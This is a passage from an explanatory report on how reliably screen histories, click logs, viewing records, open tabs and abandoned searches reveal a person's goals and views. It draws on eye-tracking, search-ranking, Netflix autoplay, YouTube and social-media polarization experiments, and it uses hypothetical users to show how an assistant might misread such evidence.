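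Participants also looked longer at the first and third adverts than at the second and fourth. The second and fourth each came straight after a page with an advert in the same place, so participants had probably learned to skip that part of the page. Two pages without adverts were enough to undo this learning. How likely a person is to look at an advert therefore depends on what they saw a minute earlier as well as on the advert itself.

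Hervet and colleagues then tested memory by asking participants to read blurred versions of the adverts, which should be easier for someone who has retained part of an advert. Only the participants whose adverts had matched the camera pages did better than a new group who had never visited the pages. Yet the match had made no difference to how long people fixated on the adverts. Two people could therefore look at an advert for the same time and only one of them retain anything from it, perhaps because it fitted what that person was already reading about.

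However, some evidence suggests that people can remember adverts they paid very little attention to. In *Does banner advertising still capture attention?*, Simonetti and Bigne gave 100 participants two tasks on a page with three banners: reading a news story and finding where to click next. Participants ignored the banners when the task demanded focus, but they could recognise banners later without having given them their full attention. An item that an eye tracker records as barely viewed may therefore still have had some effect on the user.

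Ruth could recognise the running shoes from the advert next week and still not want them. Even if the advert made her slightly more likely to buy shoes next month, it would have helped to create that goal, and its presence on her screen on Tuesday would still be poor evidence that she had the goal then.

### What the advertising industry counts

Advertisers cannot track every customer's eyes, so the industry uses software to measure whether an advert was on screen. Under the widely used standard of the Media Rating Council, an American industry body, a display advert is "viewable" if at least half of its pixels are in the visible part of the browser window for at least one continuous second. For video adverts the minimum is two seconds. The standard helps advertisers avoid paying for banners that nobody scrolled down to.

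Viewability measures whether an advert was displayed at a minimum size for a minimum time, not whether anyone looked at it or was even in the room. Ruth's shoe advert would have qualified about a second after the column loaded. A screen-history assistant that takes frequent screenshots could estimate viewability fairly well, but its estimate, like the advertiser's measure, would not show whether she looked at the advert.

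WARC, a marketing publication, reports that Lumen Research, which measures attention to advertising, put eye-tracking cameras on laptops in 500 British households. One banner was 90% viewable, but only 18% of people saw it. Another was 82% viewable, and 12% saw it. If the two percentages for each banner describe the same set of displays, people looked at roughly one in five of the first banner's viewable displays and one in seven of the second's. A Lumen researcher chose these examples for a talk about how good people are at ignoring adverts, so the figures may be unusually low. Their strength is that they come from people using their own laptops at home.

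These figures may not carry over to a social-media feed on a phone. A feed usually places an advert between two posts and across the full width of the screen, so a reader cannot skip it just by learning to ignore the right-hand side. Barreto (2013), in *Do users look at banner ads on Facebook?*, used eye tracking on a social network, but with only 20 participants, and feeds have changed a great deal since then.

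### Reordering Google's results

People want search results much more than adverts, so clicks on results might reliably show what they are looking for. Joachims and colleagues tested this by changing the order of the results without telling the searchers.

The researchers gave every student the same ten questions. Five required finding a particular web page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses, and five required finding a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. The students chose their own search terms. In the first experiment, they saw Google's results in their original order, with the adverts removed.

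The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often and at the lower ones much less. Before clicking on the first result, they had looked at the second in 57% of cases, the third in 30% and the fifth in 9%. Five or six results usually fitted on the screen without scrolling, so the fifth was normally displayed, but students rarely looked at it before clicking on the first.

The students also clicked on the first result far more often than on the second, although they had looked at both. Google may have put the better result first, or students may have preferred whatever came first. To separate these explanations, Joachims and colleagues ran a second experiment with 22 new students, 16 of whom gave usable recordings. A proxy server between the students and Google altered the results pages without any student suspecting it. Six students got Google's normal order, five got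 a list with the top two results swapped, and five got the whole list in reverse.

Separate judges ranked the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked for answering the question. The table counts the pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

| Order of results | Judges preferred | Student clicked only the first | Student clicked only the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
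| Normal | The first | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | The second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | The first | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | The second | 10 | 7 |

Students nearly always picked the better result when it came first, but when it came second, they picked the worse one more often than the better one. Researchers call this effect of position on choice position bias. In 2005, Joachims and colleagues attributed it to trust in Google's ranking. In 2007, they concluded only that position influences clicks, and offered trust as a conjecture about why.

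The counts also allow a rough estimate of how strongly a click indicates the better result. Across the two conditions, the judges preferred the first result on 64 pages, and students clicked on only that result on 34 of them. The judges preferred the second result on 56 pages, and students still clicked on only the first on 15 of them. A click on only the first result was therefore about twice as likely when the judges preferred it as when they preferred the second, a likelihood ratio of about 2. For a click on only the second result, the ratio is about 5 (9 of 56 pages against 2 of 64). That ratio could easily be far off because it depends on just two pages, and all the counts come from 11 students. But a higher ratio for the second result makes sense, because a student who skips the first result probably has a reason.

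Students did respond to what the results contained. When the list was reversed, they looked further down the page, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But they did not fully make up for the bad ordering, and the results they clicked on were worse on average. Joachims and colleagues measured the quality of those results by the judges' rankings, with 1 as the best, and found an average of 2.10 for the normal order and 2.45 for the reversed one.

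### A click as a comparison

Both findings led Joachims and colleagues to reject the common view that a click is an endorsement of the page. A result may get a click because it is at the top or because the results around it are poor, and a click log doesn't record how much the user trusts the search engine or how good the alternatives were. The researchers therefore treated a click as a choice among the results the person had considered.

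Suppose someone clicks on the first, third and fifth results. The main rule that Joachims and colleagues tested compares each clicked result with the results above it that the person skipped. Under this rule, the third result counts as better than the second, and the fifth counts as better than the second and the fourth. The click on the first result yields no comparison because there was nothing above it to skip.

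In the first experiment, the comparisons from this rule matched a judge's preference 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for agreement between two judges. Swapping or reversing the search results did not significantly change the rule's accuracy. When judges assessed the web pages rather than the titles and snippets, the rule matched their preferences 78.2% of the time, and the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time.

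The rule works because the eye tracker showed that people generally read down the list, so they have probably seen a result that they skipped. Students looked at the result just below a click only about half the time, so it is riskier to conclude that they rejected it. A rule that drew this conclusion scored 84.1% in the first experiment, but the score was misleading because Google tends to put better results higher. Someone who clicked on the first result every time without reading the results would have scored 62.4%. In the second experiment, that rule's accuracy fell to 70.4%.

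Gaze data also helped Joachims and colleagues interpret searches without a click, which made up about 40% of searches in the second experiment. Students usually looked at the top two results, so the researchers assumed that a student who clicked on nothing and typed a new query had seen those two and rejected them. They inferred that any result the student then clicked in the new list was better than both, which agreed with the judges 84.2% of the time. Liang and colleagues had to guess whether a user had noticed an unclicked item, but Joachims and colleagues could infer much of this from where people usually looked.

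An assistant could apply the same reasoning if its record included the options a person passed over as well as the one they chose. If Ruth had compared several laptops for Tom, the assistant might work out which one she thought was best.

### Goals supplied by the experimenter

The accuracy figures for clicks all depend on knowing what the students were looking for, because the judges needed the question to decide which result was better. An assistant that reads a screen history has the results and the clicks but has to guess the question.

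The ten questions show how wrong such a guess could be. An assistant watching one of these students would have seen searches for a dude ranch, a television chef, graduate housing at Carnegie Mellon University and the date of New York's Democratic primary. It might reasonably have recorded that the user was planning a holiday, liked cooking, was applying to graduate school and intended to vote. The question about the primary even included the phrase "excited to cast your vote". Typed searches are usually strong evidence of what a user wants, but the experimenters had set these tasks and the students were taking part for extra course credit.

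The assigned task also affects where people look. Simonetti and Bigne found that attention to banners depended on what participants were doing, and *The Impact of Advertising Location and User Task* (2014) found significant differences in visual attention between people who had a goal and people who were viewing shopping sites freely. The 37% from the camera pages therefore applies to people who were asked to read articles. Someone shopping for a camera might look at camera adverts much more often, and someone hurrying to finish a report might hardly look at any.

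Joachims and colleagues warn that they studied only one search engine and that their participants were young, well educated and experienced with search engines. A household panel like Lumen's assigns no tasks and covers a wider range of people. But its cameras record only where people look, so researchers would have to ask participants what they were trying to do.

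## Randomised experiments with autoplay and opposing views

Websites choose what to show people partly by guessing what they want. If Daniel's feed is full of cycling videos, the site's software may have detected that he likes cycling, or he may have become interested because the videos kept appearing. A longer record of his screen might never settle which came first, but a randomised experiment can, because researchers decide who gets the videos by the equivalent of a coin toss. The two groups therefore start with much the same wishes on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the videos caused the difference.

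Random assignment also fixes the likelihood ratio. A randomly assigned video is equally likely to appear whether or not the person already wanted it, so the ratio is 1, and an assistant that treats the video as a sign of what the person wants is making a mistake. None of the experiments below involved a screen-history assistant, but the researchers recorded much of what one would see, and some also measured what participants thought. Participants could still turn down or ignore what the researchers offered, so whatever they accepted was partly their own choice.

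### Switching off autoplay on Netflix

Netflix's autoplay feature, which is on by default, starts the next episode five seconds after one ends unless the viewer intervenes. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner and colleagues (2024) tested how much viewing autoplay produces. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Of the 1,203 people screened, 262 qualified. The criteria included living in the United States, watching Netflix at least three times a week and never having turned autoplay off. The researchers invited 92 of them and got usable data from 76. Half of these, chosen at random, turned autoplay off for 10 to 17 days, while the other half left it on.

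A browser extension checked that nobody changed the autoplay setting during the study. Netflix stores the setting with the account, so it also applied to the televisions that most participants watched on. Afterwards, the participants requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave them to the researchers, who could then compare the study period with the previous six months. They counted viewings less than ten minutes apart as one session.

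Turning autoplay off shortened the average session by 17.6 minutes relative to the control group, a little under a third of the roughly 56 minutes that sessions had lasted before the study. Daily viewing, usually 50 minutes, rose in both groups during the study, perhaps because taking part kept Netflix on participants' minds, but it rose by 21 minutes less in the group without autoplay. People in that group also took about 24 seconds longer to start the next episode. The time between sessions did not measurably change.

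Netflix's records do not show whether anyone was watching. Several participants said they used Netflix as background noise or to fall asleep, and one put on *Pup Academy* for their dog. Some of the missing minutes might therefore have played to nobody. Hu and colleagues' discount for programmes left running was meant to correct for this problem. Either way, a viewing log would have made the people with autoplay look keener on Netflix than the people without it, even though the groups were assigned at random.

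The extra viewing was not necessarily unwanted. Before the study, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Yet 62% disagreed that they liked content to play automatically, even though all of them had autoplay on. After trying Netflix without it, about half of the group planned to turn it back on and about a third planned to keep it off. One person wanted it back to avoid leaving a comfortable bed to look for the remote, so the inconvenience had probably kept some people from watching episodes they would have enjoyed. Another found that pressing the button made them notice they were on their third episode. In *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, the study's lead author, Brennan Schaffner, told UChicago News that five seconds is hardly enough time for viewers to reconsider why they opened Netflix.

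The experiment shows that the default produced a good deal of viewing, but not which episodes a particular person would have skipped without it. An assistant should therefore give more weight to an episode that someone started than to one that started automatically. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports an experiment on Netflix's recommendations, makes a similar distinction. It measures how much people rely on recommendations using only the first thing they play in each session, so viewing that merely continues doesn't affect the result.

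Counting titles instead of minutes would create a different error. In the six months before the autoplay study, trailers, previews and other promotional clips took up less than 2% of participants' viewing time but made up 46% of the entries in their records. The clips lasted about 13 seconds on average and included banners that play as soon as the home page opens. If an assistant listed everything a person had "viewed", nearly half of the list would be advertising. Schaffner and colleagues also found that participants had already seen a promotional clip for 60% of the new titles they began. As with the Lisbon adverts, there is no figure for how often people saw clips for titles they never began.

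### One person in two versions of YouTube

In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) got a different result for viewing time. They built a phone app for watching YouTube videos and gave it to 46 people in the United States who wanted to change how they used YouTube. The app's Explore version filled the home page with recommendations, showed related videos under the one playing, and started the next video automatically. The Focus version had no autoplay or related videos, and it hid recommendations unless the user turned them on. Participants used each version for a week, and the researchers balanced the order. In a third week, participants could switch between the two.

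The median participant spent 117 minutes in Explore and 145 minutes in Focus, so people watched for longer without autoplay. The two versions also differed in several other ways, so this does not contradict the Netflix result. Explore added the word "viral" to every search, which made it harder to find anything specific. Participants could also switch to the real YouTube app, which they estimated they had been using for a median of 87 minutes a day, so a frustrating version may have lost some viewing time to it.

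The app affected what people watched. The median participant played 7.5 videos from searches in Focus but 2 in Explore. One participant using Focus played two morning yoga routines in a row. In Explore, the same person went from a relaxation video to a celebrity cooking challenge and then to a popular hip-hop video. An assistant would note an interest in yoga from the first record and might note an interest in celebrities from the second. Both records are accurate, but the person found the yoga videos by searching, while the app's design had much more influence over the other three. Participants also felt more in control in Focus, with a median rating of 5 out of 7 compared with 4.1 in Explore.

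Viewing time can therefore rise or fall when an app stops choosing for people, and, as with Mina and Joe, it does not show how much of the viewing they wanted. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social-media use, found that the gap between how long people meant to stay and how long they stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did. A screen history records session length but usually not how long the person meant to stay.

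### Paying people to follow the other side

In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid Twitter users to have opposing views appear in their feeds. In October 2017, a survey firm asked 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited Twitter at least three times a week how far they agreed with ten statements about policy. The researchers used the answers to place each person on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative.

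A week later, the researchers offered a random selection of these people $11 to follow an automated account for a month. They said the account would repost 24 messages a day but did not say what the messages would be about. Republicans got an account that reposted liberal politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups. Democrats got a conservative equivalent. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans accepted.

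Participants could earn up to $18 more by completing weekly surveys about the posts. To check that people were looking, the account also posted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it just before each survey. Only half of those who followed the account could identify the animal. Of the 181 Republicans who followed it, 53 answered every question about the posts correctly. Exposure therefore did not guarantee attention, even among people paid to look.

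At the end of the month, neither Republicans nor Democrats had moved towards the views they had been shown. Republicans who had received the offer were 0.12 points more conservative than those who had not. Democrats who had received it were 0.02 points more liberal, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Bail and colleagues also estimate larger effects for Republicans who complied with the experiment, at 0.19 points for those who followed the account and 0.60 for those who answered every question. Much of the increase comes from the method, so the figures don't show that people disagreed more the more closely they read. Estimates of this kind take the overall difference between people who received the offer and people who did not, and attribute all of it to those who complied, so the estimated effect on each person is larger when fewer people count as having complied.

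The researchers could not establish why the Republicans moved. The posts may have provoked them, or the Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or to hearing so much from politicians and other prominent people.

### Offering news subscriptions at random

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, ran a much larger experiment with a gentler intervention. In early 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey. Near the end, Levy offered a random third of them subscriptions to four liberal news outlets, such as MSNBC and the *New York Times*, and another third subscriptions to four conservative ones, such as Fox News and the *Wall Street Journal*. The rest got no offer. Levy paid nobody to subscribe, but told people that subscribing could expose them to new perspectives. They only had to click Facebook's usual "Like Page" button. Among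 people offered outlets that matched their politics, 59% subscribed to at least one, compared with 48% of those offered outlets from the other side.

After that, Facebook's algorithm selected which of the outlets' posts to show, and participants chose what to read. Levy could follow both steps for 1,835 people who had installed a browser extension. Over two weeks, offering people outlets with opposing views added 31 posts from those outlets to a person's feed. This was a small increase, since people in the control group saw over 2,300 posts in the same period, including 266 from leading news outlets. The offer still raised average visits to the opposing outlets' websites from 1.7 to about 3.

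Two months after the offers, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. The offers had no detectable effect on their political opinions, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a very small one. Their feelings about the other party did change slightly. Participants rated both parties from 0 to 100, and the gap between the two ratings was 0.58 points smaller for people offered opposing outlets than for people offered matching ones.

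Levy found a little less hostility where Bail and colleagues had found Republicans moving further away. One reason Levy suggests is that people may find the other side's politicians and commentators more annoying than its news outlets. Another is that Bail and colleagues paid participants to keep following the account, whereas Levy's participants could ignore anything they disliked. Someone angered by MSNBC would probably have ignored it in Levy's experiment but might have read it if paid.

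A third experiment found no effect in either direction. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes how researchers reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users during the 2020 American election. The users saw more content from the other side, but none of the eight attitudes the researchers measured changed detectably.

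### What an assistant would have inferred

Suppose an assistant watched the screens in Levy's experiment and tried to place each person between a typical liberal and a typical conservative. The random offers created two initially similar groups, one with more liberal news on their screens and one with more conservative news. The table shows how far apart these groups ended up, as a share of the gap between liberals and conservatives in the control group.

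| What the assistant uses | Gap between the two groups, as a share of the ordinary gap |
| --- | --- |
| News in the Facebook feed | 36% |
| News sites visited | 14% |
| Political opinions given in the survey | 0.8% at most |

An assistant that judged people by their feeds would have concluded that the two groups were more than a third as far apart as ordinary liberals and conservatives. If it had used their visits to websites, which require some engagement, it would have made a smaller mistake. But even the visits greatly exaggerated the difference in opinion. (Levy measured feeds and visits in the group with the browser extension, and opinions in the larger group that took the second survey, so the comparison is not exact.)

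In the same data, people in the control group visited the websites of outlets that matched their politics about 13 times in two weeks, and those of opposing outlets fewer than twice. Ordinary browsing therefore tracks political attitudes, and an assistant that considered all of a person's visits would usually identify their political side correctly. Its mistakes would come from treating visits that followed a random offer as equally good evidence of the person's attitudes.

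Accepting a subscription offer took a deliberate click, but it was still weak evidence of a person's politics. People accepted 59% of offers that matched their politics and 48% of those that opposed them, so they were only about 1.2 times as likely to accept a matching offer. If the same rates applied to liberals and conservatives, seeing someone accept an offer of liberal outlets would have raised an assistant's estimate of the probability that they were liberal from 50% to about 55%. Subscribing to the *New York Times* on Facebook without being prompted is probably stronger evidence, but the subscription looks the same in both cases. Two months later, few participants seemed to remember which outlets they had accepted.

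Offers of matching outlets added 64 posts to people's Facebook feeds, about twice as many as offers of opposing outlets did. This was partly because fewer people accepted the opposing offers, but Levy found that Facebook's algorithm was the largest cause. It showed people fewer posts from an opposing outlet even when they had subscribed to it, probably because it ranks posts partly by how the person has behaved before. A feed therefore depends partly on its owner's earlier browsing, just as the advert that followed Daniel's search depended on the search.

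In the Twitter experiment, an assistant would have seen around 700 liberal posts in a month on a Republican's screen, from an account that the person had chosen to follow. It might reasonably have written that the user was interested in liberal politics, or even sympathetic to it. But the researchers gave the liberal account only to Republicans, so anybody who knew this could have inferred from the posts that the user was a Republican. Nothing in the posts showed how the account had been assigned.

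### Reading in order to disagree

One possible explanation for the Twitter result is that people argue with what they read. Bail and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw messages that conflicted with their views thought of objections and became more committed to their own views. Someone who reads this way might open every link, reread the paragraphs they most dislike and write long replies, so by most measures of engagement they would look like an enthusiast.

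Levy's results suggest that some people read the other side's news more calmly. Among the questions in his measure of hostility, the offers had the most effect on the one about how hard people found it to see things from each party's point of view. He suggests that participants learned some of the other party's arguments and came to understand its position without being convinced. Those who accepted opposing outlets also scored slightly higher on measures of openness than those who declined, which would fit with curiosity. Participants also shared more posts from opposing outlets, sometimes without adding a comment. People may share a post because they find it important, so sharing does not show that they agree with it.

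Neither experiment studied reading that people do for their own work. A journalist researching an article looks for particular sources and stops when she has what she needs, whereas participants in the Twitter experiment were sent 24 posts a day and tested on them every week. That experiment is therefore not evidence that Ruth supports bus lanes more strongly after reading the column.

An assistant could be almost certain what Ruth was working on and still have learned nothing about which side she was on. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30% of people writing about bus lanes would copy passages from this column, compared with 0.1% of everyone else. Ruth's copying then has a likelihood ratio of 300 for the claim that she is writing about bus lanes. But if writers who support the lanes are as likely to copy from the column as writers who oppose them, it has a ratio of 1 for the claim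 that she opposes them.

A student whose tutor set the column as homework is closer to a participant in a randomised experiment. The tutor chose what appeared on the student's screen, and everyone in the class got the same text whatever they thought about buses. The students may not even be interested in the topic.

The experiments also measured averages, which can hide large differences between people. The Republicans' average shift of 0.12 points could mean that they all moved by that amount, or that about one in eight moved a whole point and the rest did not move. Levy's result of almost no change could include people who moved in opposite directions. He checked whether liberals and conservatives had reacted differently and found no sign of a backlash, but this compares large groups. The researchers know what happened after each participant received an offer, but can only estimate from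 other people what would have happened to that participant without it.

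## Activity logs of notifications, open tabs and unfinished tasks

In a laboratory study, the researcher sets the task, and participants usually work on one thing at a time. In ordinary computer use, people break off to answer messages, leave pages open for weeks and drop tasks without telling anyone. To study this, researchers have to record people for days or weeks without setting them tasks. A screen-history assistant also records people this way.

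### A screenshot every five seconds

In the Human Screenome Project, Byron Reeves, Nilam Ram, Thomas Robinson and colleagues at Stanford University record what people see on their phones. Volunteers install software that takes a screenshot every few seconds while the phone is in use and sends it, encrypted, to a research server. *Balancing media selections over time*, which draws on recordings of 178 adults, uses a five-second interval because it captures much faster behaviour than earlier research could, and because a shorter interval might burden the phones.

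Screenshot collections are now very large. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a repository of about 170 million screenshots from 257 adults. *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (2026) uses 111 million screenshots collected from 145 people over a year, or just over a thousand hours of phone use per person.

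*Identification, Impacts, and Opportunities of Three Common Measurement Considerations* (Muise, Ram and colleagues, 2023) used two weeks of screen recordings from 115 Americans to study how political content reaches people. The researchers labelled 125,473 screenshots by hand as political or not, then trained software to label the rest from the words in them. Political content took up 1.7% of the average participant's screen time. Almost half of the stretches of political content lasted five seconds, the shortest the method can detect, and 63% lasted ten seconds or less. The longest, a viewing of *The Joe Rogan Experience*, lasted nearly half an hour.

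The software's errors may make the stretches look shorter than they were. If it missed one frame in the middle of a long video, it would split the video into two stretches, and a false detection could create a five-second stretch where none existed. But the general picture is still plausible, because it fits the common experience of scrolling through a feed.

A single frame is therefore poor evidence of what someone was doing. A frame from the half-hour viewing could look much like one from a clip someone scrolled past. Muise and colleagues suggest that the short stretches may include notifications people had signed up for and unwelcome views from the other side. An assistant that counts stretches gives a glance the same weight as half an hour. If it adds up time instead, stretches of ten seconds or less make up only 17% of the total. Time is probably the better guide because longer viewing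 tends to be more intentional, but it can fail badly, as it did with Hu and colleagues' television sets.

The app in use can also be a poor guide to what a person is viewing. The average participant saw only 9% of their political content in a news app, and spent more than three-quarters of their time in news apps on things like sport, weather and gossip. The participant who spent the largest share of their time on political content saw none of it in a news app.

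*Text Extraction and Retrieval from Smartphone Screenshots* (2018) cites earlier research in which laptop users switched between different kinds of content as often as every 19 seconds. At that pace, a ten-minute Computer History entry would cover about 30 switches, and its summary paragraph would have to leave most of them out.

### When someone else changes the subject

Some of these switches begin with an alert. For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the work computers of 27 people at Microsoft over two weeks, for a total of 2,267 hours. Their software recorded which windows were open and in use, a few kinds of keystroke, and every alert from email or instant messaging. They interviewed 14 of the participants afterwards.

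Participants received about four email alerts and three message alerts an hour. They switched to the relevant program within 15 seconds of 41% of the email alerts and 71% of the message alerts. Many meant to go straight back to work but took much longer to return.

| | Email alert | Message alert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time before returning to any of the suspended windows | 9.5 minutes | 8 minutes |
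| Average further time before resuming the original task | about 16 minutes | 11 to 12 minutes |

After 27% of alerts, participants took more than two hours to resume what they had been doing. These times are approximate, because Iqbal and Horvitz counted a task as resumed once the person had spent more than 15 seconds in its window, and some people may have started thinking about it sooner. The times also varied widely around the averages.

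During the diversion, participants did more than deal with the alert. They opened emails at about seven times their usual rate and visited webmail about four times as often as usual. The log could therefore show emails on several unrelated subjects because of a single message.

Suppose that on Wednesday, while Ruth is revising her reply to the column, an email about a colleague's leaving party arrives at 2:10. She answers it, reads other emails and clicks through her open windows. If she takes the average time to return to her reply, she resumes it at about 2:36. Two complete ten-minute log entries and more than half of a third would then be mostly about the party and other people's emails, even though her goal has been the same all afternoon. An assistant that judged her priorities by time might conclude that she was organising the party, much as a research assistant in one field trial misread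 a notification.

The timing of a switch helps to show whether an alert prompted it. Iqbal and Horvitz attributed a switch to an alert if it came within 15 seconds, and a rough calculation supports this rule. When participants did not respond to an email alert at once, they took seven and a half minutes on average to open the email program. If they had been checking email about that often regardless of alerts, only about 3% of alerts would have been followed by a check within 15 seconds. The actual figure was 41%, so most of the quick switches were probably responses to the alert. An assistant could use the same rule, but only if its log recorded when each alert arrived.

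This study is nearly twenty years old, and its participants all worked for one software company. People now also get alerts on phones and watches, which a computer log would miss. Other interruptions involve no device. *Conversations Amidst Computing*, a companion study by Iqbal and Horvitz, examined conversations that interrupt computer work. If Tom had stopped at Ruth's desk to talk about the party, her log might show an idle window but not the reason.

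### Why tabs stay open

Participants in the Microsoft study returned sooner to windows that they could still see, and some left windows open to help them resume their work. People use browser tabs in the same way. *Tabs.do* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2021) summarises an earlier study by members of the same group at Carnegie Mellon University, who interviewed ten academics or other researchers four times each over two weeks about the tabs on their work computers, and surveyed another 103 people.

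People kept tabs open to save their place in a task and as reminders, which soon stopped working as the tabs piled up. Some tabs formed reading lists that people never read. *Overcoming Tab Overload* (Aupperlee, 2021), the university's own account, adds that people feared having to search for the information again. They also felt invested in their tabs, which made the tabs hard to close even when having so many left people overwhelmed or ashamed. Aniket Kittur, who led the research, said that people feared that "as soon as something went out of sight, it was gone".

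A user may keep an article open for three weeks because they urgently need it, or because they don't want to lose it even though they will never read it. If people keep tabs open for abandoned tasks almost as often as for active ones, an open tab is only weak evidence that a task is still active, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. The tab's age doesn't help much either, since the user may have left it open for another week only because closing it felt like a loss.

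People's browsing habits also differ. Ma, Lassila and colleagues (2023) interviewed 16 people and surveyed 400 about cluttered browsing, and traced the clutter partly to the importance and complexity of people's tasks and partly to habits such as how they close tabs. Forty open tabs could be normal for one person and a sign of a large project for another, so an assistant would need to know what was usual for its user.

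Tabs are more informative in groups. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of tabs belong with at least one other tab from the same task. Three hotel pages and a list of things to do in Madrid are much stronger evidence of a trip than one hotel page, though the user may have dropped the trip. The researchers' browser extension, Tabs.do, suggested groups and let people schedule each one, give it a priority, or file it under "Maybe / Someday" or "Completed". These labels provide information that an open tab lacks, but only if the user takes the trouble to add them.

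### Searches that end without a click

An open tab suggests that a task may be unfinished, but a search that ends without a click may have succeeded, because the person may have read the answer on the results page. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) pointed this out in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* and called it good abandonment. Search engines used to treat such searches as failures.

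The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 searches from one week in 2008. In each case, the person had neither clicked on anything nor searched again within 24 hours. The researchers read each query and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. "1 USD in GBP" qualified, but "free ringtones" did not, because the person presumably wanted to download something. The table shows the share of abandoned searches that a results page could have answered, including some the researchers were unsure about.

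| Country | On phones | On computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits. Li and colleagues checked what Google had displayed and found that the page clearly or possibly answered 70% of these searches on phones and 56% on computers. Those searches were roughly a third of all abandoned searches on phones and a seventh of those on computers. The researchers had no record of what users wanted, so even these lower figures depend on their interpretation of a few typed words.

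Many people search without intending to click on a result. *The Anatomy of Relevance* (2015) cites a finding that a large share of searches abandoned without a click came from people who had planned from the start to find the answer on the results page.

Search engines now often answer questions directly, so a search can succeed without a click. In a Microsoft study, *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), trained judges watched recordings of complete search sessions, including scrolling and later queries, and decided whether each search had succeeded. They judged 53.2% of the 1,895 searches without a click successful, and 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click unsuccessful. The sample deliberately included extra sessions that were hard to interpret, so these are not the rates for ordinary searches. Still, they show that whether someone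 clicked doesn't settle whether they got what they wanted.

Hwang and colleagues also trained a model to reproduce the judges' verdicts from logged behaviour. For a search without a click, the model counts some time on the page, little scrolling and no struggle to reword the query as signs of success. Its balanced accuracy on these searches (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for an older rule for abandoned searches.

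If the model is equally accurate on successes and failures, a prediction of success has a likelihood ratio of about 2. In this sample, that would raise the probability that an abandoned search had succeeded from 53% to about 71%. Such predictions are useful to a company comparing two versions of a search engine over millions of searches, but they are a weak basis for a note about one person. The judges also had to infer whether searches had succeeded, since nobody asked the searchers.

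None of this undermines what Joachims and colleagues inferred from searches without a click, because their students then typed a new query, which is good evidence that the results page had not given them the answer.

### Changing course midway

A person can also finish a task with a different aim from the one they started with. In *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues built a test for AI assistants from recordings of ten people using the web. Each participant spent 40 minutes giving spoken instructions to an experimenter who operated the computer. The 107 tasks were open-ended, such as buying an outfit for a formal event, and participants gave 1,885 instructions in total.

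Some participants changed their minds when they learned something new. In one example, the user asks for the cheapest product, checks its reviews, then tells the assistant to go back and select the one to the right. A note written after the first instruction would have the wrong product. Ye and colleagues do not report how often this happened. The tasks were also not the participants' own, so people spending their own money might change their minds more or less often.

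The best AI system tested carried out every instruction correctly in 14.0% of tasks, compared with 93.4% for a human operator. A single mistake failed the whole task, and the system got 76.7% of individual steps right. About 43% of its errors came from clicking in the wrong place after interpreting the instruction correctly. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. But even these systems were given the user's own words. If the same person had been shopping alone, the log would have recorded only that they opened the reviews and went back.

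### Four endings for a flight booking

On a Monday in April, Daniel opens an airline's website and chooses a flight to Lisbon on 9 May and a return flight on 12 May. He types his name and reaches a page showing the total price, £214. He stops there and leaves the half-filled form open in a tab. Any of the following could be true.

- He gave up the aim. The price decided him against the trip.
- He postponed it. He is waiting for his manager to approve the cost.
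- He finished it elsewhere. That evening he booked the same flights on his phone.
- He got the answer without clicking any further. He only wanted the full price for a budget request, and the airline does not display it until this stage.

(In the last case he may sometimes not need the form at all. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, list flights among the kinds of answer that appear directly on mobile results pages.)

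At the moment he stops, the log is the same in all four cases. An assistant has to wait for later entries and may have to draw conclusions from their absence. The next table assumes the four endings were equally likely to begin with and uses invented figures for the chance that a week passes without a relevant entry.

| Ending | Later entry that would point to it | Chance of a silent week | Probability after a silent week |
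| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave up | A message saying he will not go | 0.9 | 36% |
| Postponed | A reminder to book, or a return to the form | 0.4 | 16% |
| Finished elsewhere | A confirmation email, or a check-in page | 0.3 | 12% |
| Got the answer | The figure £214 typed into a budget | 0.9 | 36% |

With these figures, an offer to help Daniel finish the booking after a silent week would be welcome about one time in six. If he had already booked on his phone and an agent completed the form without asking, he would have two tickets.

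A confirmation email with his name and these dates would be the strongest evidence in the table, because people seldom receive one without a booking. The absence of one is weaker evidence, since the email may have gone to an account that he reads only on his phone. A return to the form is good evidence that he had postponed the booking, but until he returns, the log looks the same as if he had given up. The price in a budget is ambiguous, because he may have wanted it for the budget all along, or he may have meant to book, changed his mind and then told his manager what the trip would have cost.

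Waiting resolves some of the uncertainty. Two hours of inactivity on a task mean very little, because many tasks in the Microsoft study were still suspended after that long. By 10 May the outbound flight has left, so Daniel can't still be planning to book it. If he was typing at his office computer all day on the 9th, he was probably not on the plane, but if the computer was idle, he may have been in Lisbon or ill at home.

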